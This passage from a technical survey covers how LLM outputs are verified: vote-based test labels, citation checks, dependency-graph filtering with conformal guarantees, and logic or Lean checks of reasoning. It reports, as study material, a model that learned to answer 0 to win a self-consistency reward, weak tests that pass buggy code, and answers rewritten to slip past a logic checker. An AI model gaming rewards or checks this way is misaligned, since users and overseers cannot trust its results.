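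In another exercise, the function has to convert a number to binary and put "db" at each end. The inputs included 0, for which the correct output is "db0db". This was a good test, but ChatGPT's program and all the candidates returned "dbdb", so the vote accepted the wrong output as correct.

A vote is useful only if wrong programs tend to disagree. *rStar-Coder* (2025), which labels test outputs by a vote among 16 candidates, explicitly assumes that incorrect solutions are more likely to diverge than to produce the same wrong outputs on several inputs. With three candidates that each have a 10% chance of failing on an input, two or more would fail in 2.8% of cases if their failures were independent, and in 10% if they always failed together.

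Real models are somewhere in between. According to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), errors in model-written code cluster tightly, while human errors vary much more. Even so, votes can be fairly accurate. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a 5.27% false-positive rate for test outputs labelled by eight candidates, and higher accuracy with more candidates.

Tests written by people can be too narrow as well. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on MBPP, a set of Python tasks with about three tests each, and compared using those tests as the reward with using about a hundred other tests per task. In the main experiment, the original tests accepted 2,821 programs that failed the larger set, and about 48% of these had real bugs. Rerunning the original tests does not help, because a wrong program that passes them once will pass them every time. The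 damage to the trained models was small, however. After 400 training steps, the two versions of the main model differed by 0.20 percentage points on new tasks.

Voting can fail more severely as a reward, because a model can learn to repeat the same answer whether or not it is correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model rewarded whenever its final answer matched the majority of its own attempts. It learned to answer 0 to unrelated science questions. In one case its reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams of sucrose, but its final answer was still 0 and received the full reward. Researchers have not settled when this kind of training works, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to identify when a majority vote can replace verification.

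### Real papers that do not support the sentence

Most of FacTool's mistakes on citations were matching errors. It rejected a real paper on MDMA-assisted psychotherapy because of its title, and rejected "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" even though the citation listed the correct authors.

A more important limit comes from how FacTool defines the claim, which contains the cited paper's title, year and authors but not the sentence that cites it. FacTool would therefore accept a review's citation of a real paper for a finding that the paper never reported. Chern and colleagues say in a footnote that they leave checking whether the cited paper is suitable for future work.

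Checking whether a source exists is still useful. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten systems with web search. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links failed to load and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition close to FacTool's but adds fields for the publication venue and a web address or identifier. Its rules allow for variations in authors' names and for preprints that later appear in a journal, which should avoid some false alarms.

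Neither check covers what the source says. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined the citations of three models that searched biomedical databases. Only about 0.7% of the 4,863 citations were fabricated. But when GLM-5.1, one of the three models, compared the real papers with the claims they were cited for, it found no support in 15.9% of cases. Opus 4.7, which was not one of the three, found no support in 10.6%, and a small check by non-experts also flagged fewer cases than GLM-5.1 did, so the exact rate is uncertain.

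One answer gave a vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 as about 91% and cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly correct and the paper was real, but the paper did not support the figure. A verifier can find this error only if the claim includes both the sentence and its source.

Extracting such pairs is harder than extracting bibliographic details. A bug in Jeong's first extraction left about 11% of the snippets with only a fragment of a reference and no claim. The judging model tended to label these snippets "not supported", so Jeong had to extract and judge them again.

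### Checkable claims and claims an answer depends on

FacTool defines a claim in each task as something its tools can check. Python can evaluate a multiplication, so a maths claim is an operation. Google Scholar lists titles, years and authors, so a citation claim consists of those details. The project's software page, GAIR-NLP's *Factuality Detection for Generative AI*, accurately describes FacTool's scope as detecting "calculation errors" in mathematics and "hallucinated scientific literatures" in reviews.

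An answer can also depend on claims that a calculator can't test. In the glasses solution, the decisive claim is that the total cost equals 5,364,765 × $5, and the evidence for checking it is the wording of the question. An extractor would have to state what the multiplication is supposed to represent, and a verifier would have to compare that with the rule about every second glass.

*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) found that the most frequent errors on word problems in two Arabic dialects were mistakes in setting up the problem, such as misreading a percentage. There were also arithmetic errors. One solution gave 175 + 140 + 280 as 695 instead of 595, an error FacTool's method would catch.

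Checking the setup usually requires a language model, which is less reliable than a calculator. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) separates calculator errors from false premises (misreading the problem) and false rules (applying the wrong operation). In one of its examples, 80 of 200 students like basketball, 60 like chess and 40 like both. A solution adds 80 and 60 to find how many like at least one of the two. The sum, 140, is correct, but it counts 40 students twice, so the answer should be 100.

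GPT-4o was 57.8% accurate at identifying the type of error in solutions that people had already labelled. This figure is not directly comparable with FacTool's 98% accuracy at checking single calculations, which is an easier task. The Arabic study found "wrong" solutions that were consistent with a different interpretation of an ambiguous question. A verifier that accepts only one interpretation would reject them.

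The reply about Python queues is even harder. It contains no code block, written calculation or cited paper, so FacTool's three specialised definitions would yield no claims. But its statement that the time grows with the square of the list's length depends on a sum that the reply never writes out. A list of an answer's calculations cannot include such implicit steps, and it doesn't show which later steps rely on an earlier mistake.

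## Mathematical solutions as claims that depend on each other: coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues split a solution into claims and have a language model draw a graph of which claims rely on which. Their method then deletes risky claims, along with every claim that relies on a deleted one. FActScore and FacTool grade answers, whereas this method returns shorter answers, and the user chooses how often they may contain an error.

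### Why a step cannot be judged alone

In one of the paper's examples, the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a straight line, and the task is to find p + q. The table shows GPT-4's solution and what each step relies on.

| Step | Content | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slope is (−17 − (−14))/(p + 2 − p) = −3/2 | the question |
| 2 | The slope is also (−14 − (−5))/(p − 2) = −9/(p − 2) | the question |
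| 3 | Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2) | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Solving gives p = 8 | 3 |
| 5 | The slope is also (q − (−5))/(13 − 2) = (q + 5)/11 | the question |
| 6 | Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11 | 1, 5 |
| 7 | Solving gives q = −16.5 | 6 |
| 8 | So p + q = 8 + (−16.5) = −8.5 | 4, 7 |

Step 7 is wrong. If (q + 5)/11 is −3/2, then q + 5 is −16.5 and q is −21.5, so the correct answer is −13.5. The addition in step 8 is done correctly, but one of the numbers being added is wrong.

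An older filter, by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, treats every step separately. It removed step 2 along with the two false steps, but kept step 3. The shortened solution therefore contains the phrase "Setting these equal" after giving only one slope, and the reader can't tell where −9/(p − 2) comes from. The graph-based filter kept steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. It removed step 4, which is true, but none of the remaining steps depends on it.

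Decontextualization would not fully solve the problem. An extractor could rewrite step 3 as "Setting −3/2 equal to −9/(p − 2)", which is readable on its own, but a verifier would still need step 2 for the reason the two expressions should be equal. Putting every premise into the claim itself, as MedScore does with conditions, would make the last claim nearly as long as the solution.

### Two definitions of factuality

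Let X be the question, Y the answer, S(Y) the set of claims in it, and C_true the body of accepted knowledge, such as a mathematics textbook. An answer has *independent factuality* if

for every claim y in S(Y), C_true implies y.

*Coherent factuality* applies to an ordered list of claims (y₁, …, yₙ). The list has this property if

for every i from 1 to n, yᵢ is deducible from (y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), X and C_true.

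Each claim must follow from the earlier claims, the question and accepted knowledge. Order matters, so a solution has to define a variable before using it. A coherently factual list remains so if claims are cut from the end, but removing one from the middle can leave all the later claims unsupported.

What counts as accepted knowledge also depends on the question. A solution can normally use the fact that the square root of 2 is irrational without proof, but not when the task is to prove it.

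### Drawing the dependency graph

In the graph, each claim is a node, and an arrow from one claim to another means that the second relies on the first. The *ancestors* of a claim are all the claims it relies on, directly or through others. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are the ancestors of step 4.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues use GPT-4o to draw the graph, with two worked examples in the prompt. In one, the problem is to find how many vertical asymptotes y = x/(x² + 1) has. The solution has four claims: (1) asymptotes occur where the denominator is zero, (2) one must therefore solve x² + 1 = 0, (3) x² + 1 is always positive, and (4) there are no asymptotes. In the sample answer, claim 2 relies on claim 1, claim 3 on claim 2, and claim 4 on claims 2 and 3.

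The other example contains a deliberate mistake. It factors x² + 2x + 15 as (x + 3)(x − 5), and later claims use the result. The prompt tells GPT-4o to draw the arrows anyway, because the graph records only what a claim relies on. The prompt's correction, (x − 3)(x + 5), is also wrong, since it multiplies out to x² + 2x − 15, but this is harmless here for the same reason.

Arrows between false claims are useful. A claim can happen to be true even though the solution derived it from a false one, and the arrow ensures that both are removed together. Half of the graphs with any false claims had arrows between false claims.

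A graph does not have to be perfect. Rubin-Toles and colleagues call it an *approximate deducibility graph* if it meets two conditions, both about sets of claims that include all their own ancestors:

- If the claims in such a set can form a coherently factual list in some order, then every order that follows the arrows is also coherently factual.
- If they can't, then adding more claims never repairs the set.

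Extra arrows are acceptable, but missing ones can leave a claim without support. The first ten graphs from GPT-4o all met the conditions and differed from hand-drawn ideal graphs by 1.8 edits on average. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, only four of the first ten met the conditions, and the average difference was 10.7 edits.

### Scoring and removing claims

The next step gives each claim a risk score. GPT-4 writes five more solutions to the same problem, and the program counts how many of them support the claim. A claim that few of them support gets a high score. As with FacTool's votes on code, a mistake that the model makes every time gets a low risk score. Human judgments of correctness are used only later, when the threshold is set.

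A variant also uses the graph:

σ(v) = (1 − β) × σ_ind(v) + β × the median of σ_ind over the claims that rely on v

where σ_ind is the score from counting, σ is the adjusted risk, and β is 0.5. A claim looks safer if the conclusions drawn from it also reappear.

The program keeps the claims whose risk is at or below a given threshold, then removes any claim with a missing ancestor. Suppose the eight steps of the line solution have the invented risks 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. Without the graph, a threshold of 0.25 keeps steps 1, 3, 5 and 6, which is the incoherent output described above. With the graph, the same threshold also removes step 3, because step 2 is missing. Raising the threshold to 0.35 restores steps 2 and 3 and gives the coherent output. The output first includes a false step when the threshold reaches 0.6.

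### Choosing the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses examples with known outcomes to limit the error rate on new cases. The user picks an acceptable error rate, α. The examples are called the calibration set, and here they are solutions that people have checked for errors.

Each calibration solution has a limit, the lowest threshold at which an error gets through the filter. The line solution with the invented risks has a limit of 0.6. Suppose nine calibration solutions have limits of 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. The method takes the second-lowest limit, 0.35, and keeps only claims with a risk below it.

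A new solution also has a limit, but it is unknown. If the new problem comes from the same source as the other nine, its limit is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. An error gets through only if the new limit is one of the two lowest, and the chance of that is 2/10, the chosen error rate.

With n calibration solutions, the method takes the k-th lowest limit, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. Rubin-Toles and colleagues had a calibration set of 50. For α = 0.1 this means the fifth-lowest limit, and the chance of an error is 5/51, or 9.8%. If α is below 1/51, k is zero and the only safe output is an empty one. The general guarantee is

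1 − α ≤ P(the filtered solution is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower bound requires the calibration problems and the new problem to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. A filter calibrated on algebra problems therefore could not safely be used on geometry. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, used biographies, mathematics and search questions to test filters that score each claim separately. They found the guarantee was not robust to distractors or to differences between the calibration data and the new questions.

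The upper bound, which prevents the filter from being needlessly strict, also requires that each graph be an approximate deducibility graph, that two limits not be equal, and that every unfiltered solution contain an error. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), coherent filtering assumes knowledge of the true dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice. This is correct for the upper bound, but the proof of the lower bound makes no assumption about the quality of the graph, provided that people judge the filtered solutions directly.

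The guarantee also holds only on average across problems. At α = 0.1, the filter could fail on a third of the hard problems and hardly ever on the easy ones.

### Results on competition mathematics

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested the method on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The number of possible filtered versions of a solution can grow exponentially with the number of claims, so judging them all would take too long. For calibration, annotators therefore judged only whether each claim would be true if all its ancestors were true, a shortcut that relies on the graph. For testing, annotators judged whole filtered solutions without the graph, and the share of coherent solutions stayed within both bounds.

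The filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims, and 85% while keeping nearly 90% of them. The older filter fell short of the requested rates on this stricter definition. The graph therefore helped, and replacing it with a simple chain, in which each step relies on the one before, lost more claims at most settings.

An output can be free of errors and still not solve the problem. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the graph-based filter's error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the older filter. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest x for which the square root of (x − 3)² − (x − 8)² is defined. The older filter kept the correct answer, 11/2, but dropped the inequality that leads to it, while the graph-based filter kept the inequality but dropped the answer.

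In another test, the model received the question and the claims that remained after filtering, and had to complete the solution from there. Its error rate on the first attempt was 28%.

| α | Errors after coherent filtering | Errors after independent filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 10.88% | 16.56% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 18.84% |

Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest that coherent fragments are easier to build on. The comparison does not include a plain second attempt, so some of the improvement might come from trying again. Retrying would not explain the gap between the two filters, which is largest at the strictest setting.

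Missing steps also mislead automatic verifiers. GPT-4o judged pairs of solutions, one filtered by the older method and one by the graph-based method. The two outputs in each pair differed, but either both contained a false claim or neither did. GPT-4o misjudged 37% of the older method's outputs and 19% of the graph-based method's. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, so a verifier may reject a correct list of claims because an extractor or filter has left out a premise.

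The method does not work for biographies. The graphs for FActScore biographies were nonsensical and even contained cycles, in which a claim relies indirectly on itself, so there is no first claim from which to start checking.

### What the definition leaves open

Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, since a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. In one of their examples, the older filter's output goes from 1⅙ = w × 42/3 to 7/6 = 14w without first stating that 42/3 is 14. Many adults would accept this, but a pupil learning fractions might not. The guarantee therefore holds only for the annotators' standard of deducibility.

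Long solutions are a practical obstacle because GPT-4o had difficulty drawing graphs for outputs with many claims. Llama sometimes drew graphs with cycles, even for mathematics, and the researchers then replaced those graphs with a simple chain.

The definition also doesn't require relevance. A solution could add that 7 is prime and remain coherently factual. Rubin-Toles and colleagues consider a relevance requirement unnecessary because the models they studied consistently tried to answer the question. Omitting the requirement is reasonable for filtering existing answers, but the definition wouldn't discourage a model from adding irrelevant claims.

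### Keeping more of the solution

An empty output contains no errors, so a filter can meet its guarantee by deleting everything. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that coherent filtering kept only 17% of claims on average on one question-answering dataset, and often kept none.

Their alternative applies the threshold while the model is still writing. A trained scorer estimates the risk of the partial solution, and a penalty for each added claim is meant to ensure that the total only rises. Generation stops when the total passes the threshold. They report that this improved reasoning accuracy by 18.77% on average. But stopping early also loses later steps that don't rely on the doubtful one. If generation stopped at step 2 of the line solution, steps 5 and 6 would never appear.

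Wang and colleagues also offer a different guarantee, that the output contains every true claim with a chosen probability, though some false claims may remain. This could suit a reader who intends to check the solution anyway.

Better risk scores are another way to keep more claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that at strict settings the original scores can make the filter remove up to 60% of the true claims. One cause is that counting repetitions penalises unusual methods. One solution made 12 claims, all correct, but used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of an equation to its coefficients. The model rarely chose this method in its other attempts, so key steps got the worst possible score. The original filter kept none of the 12 claims, while the new one kept 9.

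The new scorer combines up to 30 features of a claim, including its repetition count, its position in the solution and its connections in the graph. Training it is difficult because the filter makes yes-or-no decisions. A small change to a score usually doesn't change any decision, so it doesn't show how to improve the scorer. Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore replace these decisions with smooth approximations during training. They then put the trained scorer into the original filter, which preserves the guarantee.

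On 202 MATH problems, the largest gain in claims kept was 141%, at α = 0.03. The filter kept 1.76 claims per problem instead of 0.73, out of an average of 7.3, but the share of coherent outputs was slightly below the target. At α between 0.05 and 0.08, the method met its targets and kept 60% to 105% more claims than the original.

Some of the features have little to do with whether a claim is true. In the Vieta example, much of one step's score came from its being the eighth claim and from its connections in the graph. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer may not work as well on reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

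### Sorting reasoning steps by function

The solutions in these experiments are fairly tidy. Many newer models also write a long reasoning trace before they answer, full of plans, doubts and corrections. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that helps people find errors in such traces. It treats each sentence as a step and uses GPT-5 to label what the step does. The examples in the table are invented for the line problem.

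| Function | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | We need the value of p + q. |
| Plan generation | Let me find the slope first. |
| Fact retrieval | Slope is the change in y divided by the change in x. |
| Active computation | −3/2 = −9/(p − 2), so p = 8. |
| Uncertainty management | Wait, that might be wrong. |
| Result consolidation | So far we have p = 8 and q = −21.5. |
| Self-checking | From x = 2 to x = 8, y falls by 9, as it should. |
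| Final answer | p + q = −13.5. |

GPT-5 also decides whether each sentence is verifiable, meaning it contains a claim someone could check against outside facts or by logic. "Let us consider this approach" and "This seems reasonable" are not verifiable. Of the 2,030 sentences in 13 traces, 1,171 (58%) were verifiable. If an extractor turned all the sentences into claims, the other 42% would wrongly count as unsupported, like the superhero comparison in the answer about beets.

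A definition such as "Let x be the number of full-price glasses" is harder to classify, because it is neither true nor false but later steps make no sense without it. ReasonDiag links only verifiable steps, so a definition that GPT-5 classed as non-verifiable would be missing from the graph.

ReasonDiag then checks the verifiable steps with web searches and a logic program. On average, it found 80.1% of the wrong steps in a trace, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 65.8% of the wrong steps, and 43.2% of its flags were correct. The researchers prioritised finding more errors over avoiding false alarms because they expect people to review the flags.

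When ReasonDiag wrongly flagged a step, it also flagged the steps that relied on it in the dependency graph, and 44.48% of all false alarms arose this way. One trace correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers. The search returned evidence about a similar but different statement, and the verifier treated it as a refutation, which led to a run of 18 flagged steps. Verdicts on early steps are therefore especially important, because the graph spreads the verifier's errors as well as the solution's.

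### Splitting steps into smaller facts

A reasoning step can contain several facts. Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, split steps into facts made up of a subject, a verb and an object. The model that writes the solution lists the earlier steps that each step depends on. A second model then splits the steps and is instructed to copy these dependencies unchanged. The system compares many solutions to the same question to select the most typical one, and does not check the facts against evidence.

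The example in the prompt is about a coin and a matchbox. The first step gives the box's inner dimensions as 1.5 by 0.75 by 0.5 inches and is split into three facts. The second gives a nickel's diameter as 0.835 inches and its thickness as 0.077 inches, and is split into two. The third step, that the nickel fits, remains a single fact that depends on the other two steps.

On these figures, the conclusion is false because the coin is wider than the box and slightly too big to fit even at an angle. Splitting the answer into claims makes the measurements easier to look up, but it doesn't test whether the conclusion follows from them.

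The splitting also introduced errors into the dependencies. Revalor and colleagues had a language model assess 1,500 graphs after comparing its judgments with a person's on a smaller sample. Only 68.8% to 77.0% of the graphs represented the dependencies accurately, depending on the model that did the splitting. This was mainly because the models sometimes left out links in complex answers. The models also differed in how many facts they produced. For difficult science questions, one averaged 15.3 facts per solution and another 24.3.

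Splitting claims this way would also distort claim precision. If a verifier accepted the five measurements in the matchbox example and rejected the conclusion, the score would be 5/6, or 0.83, although the conclusion is the only claim that answers the question.

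## Reasoning steps translated into formal logic: VeriCoT and Safe

In the matchbox example, splitting the answer into smaller facts did not test whether the nickel fits. A logic program can test this if someone first translates the sentences into formulas. VeriCoT does this for steps of general reasoning and Safe for mathematical solutions. (Safe is unrelated to SAFE, which checks claims with Google Search.) In both systems, a language model writes the formulas and a program with fixed rules checks them.

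### How VeriCoT checks a step

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each reasoning step into first-order logic, a notation for statements about objects, their properties and the relations between them. A program called Z3 then checks whether the formulas already accepted entail the new one, contradict it or leave it open. They entail it if it must be true whenever they are. To test for entailment, a solver such as Z3 looks for a situation in which the accepted formulas are true and the new one is false, and the step follows if there is none.

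If the accepted formulas neither prove nor contradict the step, a language model proposes premises that would support it. These can come from the question, a document supplied with it, or common sense. The model also translates the premises into formulas. VeriCoT discards any that contradict the accepted formulas, and Z3 tests the step again. Z3 uses all the earlier formulas, so VeriCoT does not need a model to draw a dependency graph.

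In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document states that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for benefits, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

| Step | Formula, slightly simplified | Premise added |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 and LivesWith(charlie, bob) and Parent(bob, charlie) | the same formula, from the question |
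| Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | for every person x and year y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x), from common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | for every x, if age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 and x lives with a parent, then Qualifies(x) | the same rule with "< 21", from the document |
| Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. | Qualifies(charlie) | none |

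With the added premise, Charlie can be at most 2023 − 2005 = 18, so the step about Charlie's age follows from the premises. The document's rule covers everyone under 21, so it entails the narrower rule in the answer. The conclusion then follows without further premises, and the whole chain passes.

With these formulas, VeriCoT would not report a contradiction if the answer had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", although Feng and colleagues say it would. The premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which is compatible with an age of 15 or less, so Z3 would neither prove nor contradict the step. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, such as a premise that people turn at least 17 in the eighteenth calendar year after their birth. Z3's ability to detect contradictions therefore depends on how fully the model has written down common knowledge.

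### Steps that fail

VeriCoT labels a failed step "contradiction", "ungrounded" or "untranslatable". A step is ungrounded if the model can't find suitable premises for it. It is untranslatable if the model can't express it in the available logic or keeps making syntax errors. After any failed step, VeriCoT moves on to the next one, but the chain as a whole fails.

One answer about tax law included the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications". The model could not translate this because VeriCoT's logic has no way to express possibility. After receiving the error, the model rewrote its answer without the remark, and the new version passed. The omission was harmless here, but warnings about uncertainty can be essential in legal or medical answers, and this kind of feedback encourages models to remove them.

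An ungrounded step can also be false. In one puzzle, a step assumed that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of one animal eating another, but the puzzle also stated that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT adds premises only to support particular steps and had not translated that sentence, so it labelled the step ungrounded instead of contradictory.

### Pass rates and correct answers

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about US tax law (SARA). The table's figures for failed chains are derived from the published figures.

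| Dataset | Chains | Passed | Correct answer, passed chains | Correct answer, failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

A chain passes only if every step translates, so the share of chains that VeriCoT could translate in full is at least the pass rate. The most common failure was a lack of grounding. When VeriCoT did not generate premises, only 3.3% of the ProofWriter chains passed, because even simple reasoning leaves much unstated.

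The verdicts were informative on ProofWriter, where the rules are explicit. On BioASQ, failed chains had correct answers almost as often as passed ones, and the difference could be due to chance because only about 86 chains passed. These figures don't measure the accuracy of verdicts on single steps, since faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer, and the experiments did not include human labels for the steps.

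Feng and colleagues also used the verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They first trained it on chains by Claude that had passed. Its accuracy on ProofWriter was 51.1%, compared with 47.3% after training on randomly chosen chains. On BioASQ, the figures were 79.7% and 78.5%.

They then trained the model on pairs of chains to prefer the one that had passed over the one that had failed. Pass rates rose from 23.2% to 27.8% on ProofWriter and from 22.9% to 26.8% on BioASQ. Accuracy hardly changed, rising by 0.7 percentage points on ProofWriter and falling by 0.3 on BioASQ. The model may have learned to reach the same answers through sounder reasoning, or only to write sentences that are easier to translate and support.

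### Safe: solution steps as theorems

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. GPT-4o writes a theorem for each step of a solution, with facts from the question and earlier steps as the assumptions and the new step as the conclusion. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model that writes Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem, and Lean checks each attempt.

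Every step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. Summaries and repetitions usually need no check. Translation fails if GPT-4o can't write a valid Lean statement within three attempts, which may be because Lean is poorly suited to the subject. Liu, Yuan and colleagues mention geometry and combinatorics as difficult. There is no state for a disproved step, so "not proved" can mean that the step is false, the translation is bad, or the prover failed to find a proof.

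In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution gives its original price as $36. GPT-4o wrote a theorem stating that if the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, then the original price is 36. Lean accepted the proof.

The factor of 0.4 is GPT-4o's interpretation of "60% off". Suppose the solution had confused the discount with the remaining price and answered $24. If GPT-4o had made the same mistake and written 0.6, Lean would have accepted that proof too, because 14.40/0.6 is 24. FacTool missed the same kind of setup error in the problem about glasses.

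Liu, Yuan and colleagues measured how often translation works on Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 problems from the MATH dataset. GPT-4o produced valid Lean statements for 30,809 of the 43,652 steps, or 71%, and the prover proved 81% of these statements. Of the proved steps, 56.7% belonged to solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the unproved ones. A wrong solution can contain many correct steps, so these figures are again of little use for judging the accuracy of single verdicts. They do show that one proved step is weak evidence that the final answer is correct.

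Safe therefore combines the evidence from all the steps. A small neural network learns which sequences of states tend to end in a correct answer, and uses this to score each solution. Safe multiplies that score by one from a process reward model, which estimates from the text whether the solution is likely to succeed. It then picks the solution with the highest combined score out of five.

On 500 MATH problems, Safe raised Llama 3.1's accuracy to 60.0%, from 49.1% for a single attempt. But the best process reward model alone reached 58.1%, and combining it with another ordinary reward model gave 59.6%. Across the four models tested, Safe beat the best such combination by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. It needed roughly four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model. Liu, Yuan and colleagues suggest that Safe could provide rewards for training, but leave this to future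 work because of the computation required.

### Whether the formula matches the sentence

Z3 and Lean check only the formulas, so they can't detect a translation that changes a sentence's meaning. In the Charlie example, the last formula is Qualifies(charlie), which omits the year. The model could translate the step "Charlie still qualifies in 2030" into the same formula, and Z3 would accept it even though he will be too old by then.

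A more serious case comes from a BioASQ question about whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. Claude's answer stated that molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) can pass through these channels, and concluded that therapeutic macromolecules can too. Macromolecules are heavier than 1,000 daltons, so Z3 found a contradiction.

The rewritten answer passed. It stated that macromolecules can pass through Cx43 channels, which are connexin hemichannels, and concluded that hemichannels can deliver drugs. But its formulas still include the 1,000-dalton limit and the premise that macromolecules are heavier. These formulas are consistent only if no macromolecules exist, because any rule about all macromolecules is then automatically true. The original answer failed because one formula asserted that a macromolecule exists and passes through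 a channel. The rewritten answer has no such formula, so Z3 no longer detects the conflict.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that the original reasoning or the premises are correct. As a partial safeguard, it lists the premises in plain language for people to inspect. Depending on the dataset, a language model judged that the source supported 87% to 96% of the premises taken from it, and that 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises were acceptable. These figures don't measure how accurately the steps were translated.

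Liu, Yuan and colleagues measured translation quality by having GPT-4o-mini compare each valid Lean statement with the original step. It rated 80.9% of the statements a good match and 18.6% a poor one. Some steps had no valid statement, so only 57% of all steps had a Lean version rated good. These ratings also rely on a language model's judgment, which formal checking was supposed to replace.

They reply that Safe should tolerate imperfect translations because it doesn't reject a solution for one unproved step. This helps when a poor translation makes a correct step unprovable, but much less when it makes a wrong step provable, because the network that combines the states then receives only "proved".

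### A complete proof in Lean: the local smoothing conjecture

The translation problem is much smaller when a whole argument is written in Lean. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus and for how long. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports that OpenAI obtained the AI-written proof on 18 October and completed a Lean version the next day. Both versions are public.

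Safe writes a separate theorem for each step, and any of these theorems can misrepresent the solution. In a complete Lean proof, all the steps have to fit together, and Lean accepts the final theorem only if it follows from the definitions and basic axioms. A badly translated step in the middle either breaks the proof or leaves the final theorem valid, so people only have to compare the final statement, and the definitions it relies on, with the original conjecture.

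That comparison is still necessary. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October. Of these, 42% had complete Lean proofs, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A Lean proof can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted one counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, while the papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many.

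Reliable translation on this scale is new. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a paper from May 2026 that claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks but was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result.

A Lean proof has to include the definitions and obvious steps that an ordinary explanation leaves to the reader. This makes the proof checkable but not necessarily easy to understand. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the October release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumes that an OpenAI proof extending his 2016 theorem is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it.

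Many explanations also depend on facts outside mathematics. Lean could check the sum behind the reply about Python queues, but proving that CPython shifts the items would require a formal description of CPython. Checking the advice that a deque is "a better choice" would first require a definition of "better".

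## Scientific explanations: FELM and SciClaims

A scientific explanation contains facts that a verifier can look up, such as a density, and a reason why something happens. Splitting the explanation into short claims tends to keep the facts but lose the reason. FELM, a dataset for testing factuality checkers, keeps the original wording and labels whole passages. SciClaims, a system for biomedical texts, extracts claims about results and effects but not descriptions of how researchers obtained them.

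### How FELM divides and labels answers

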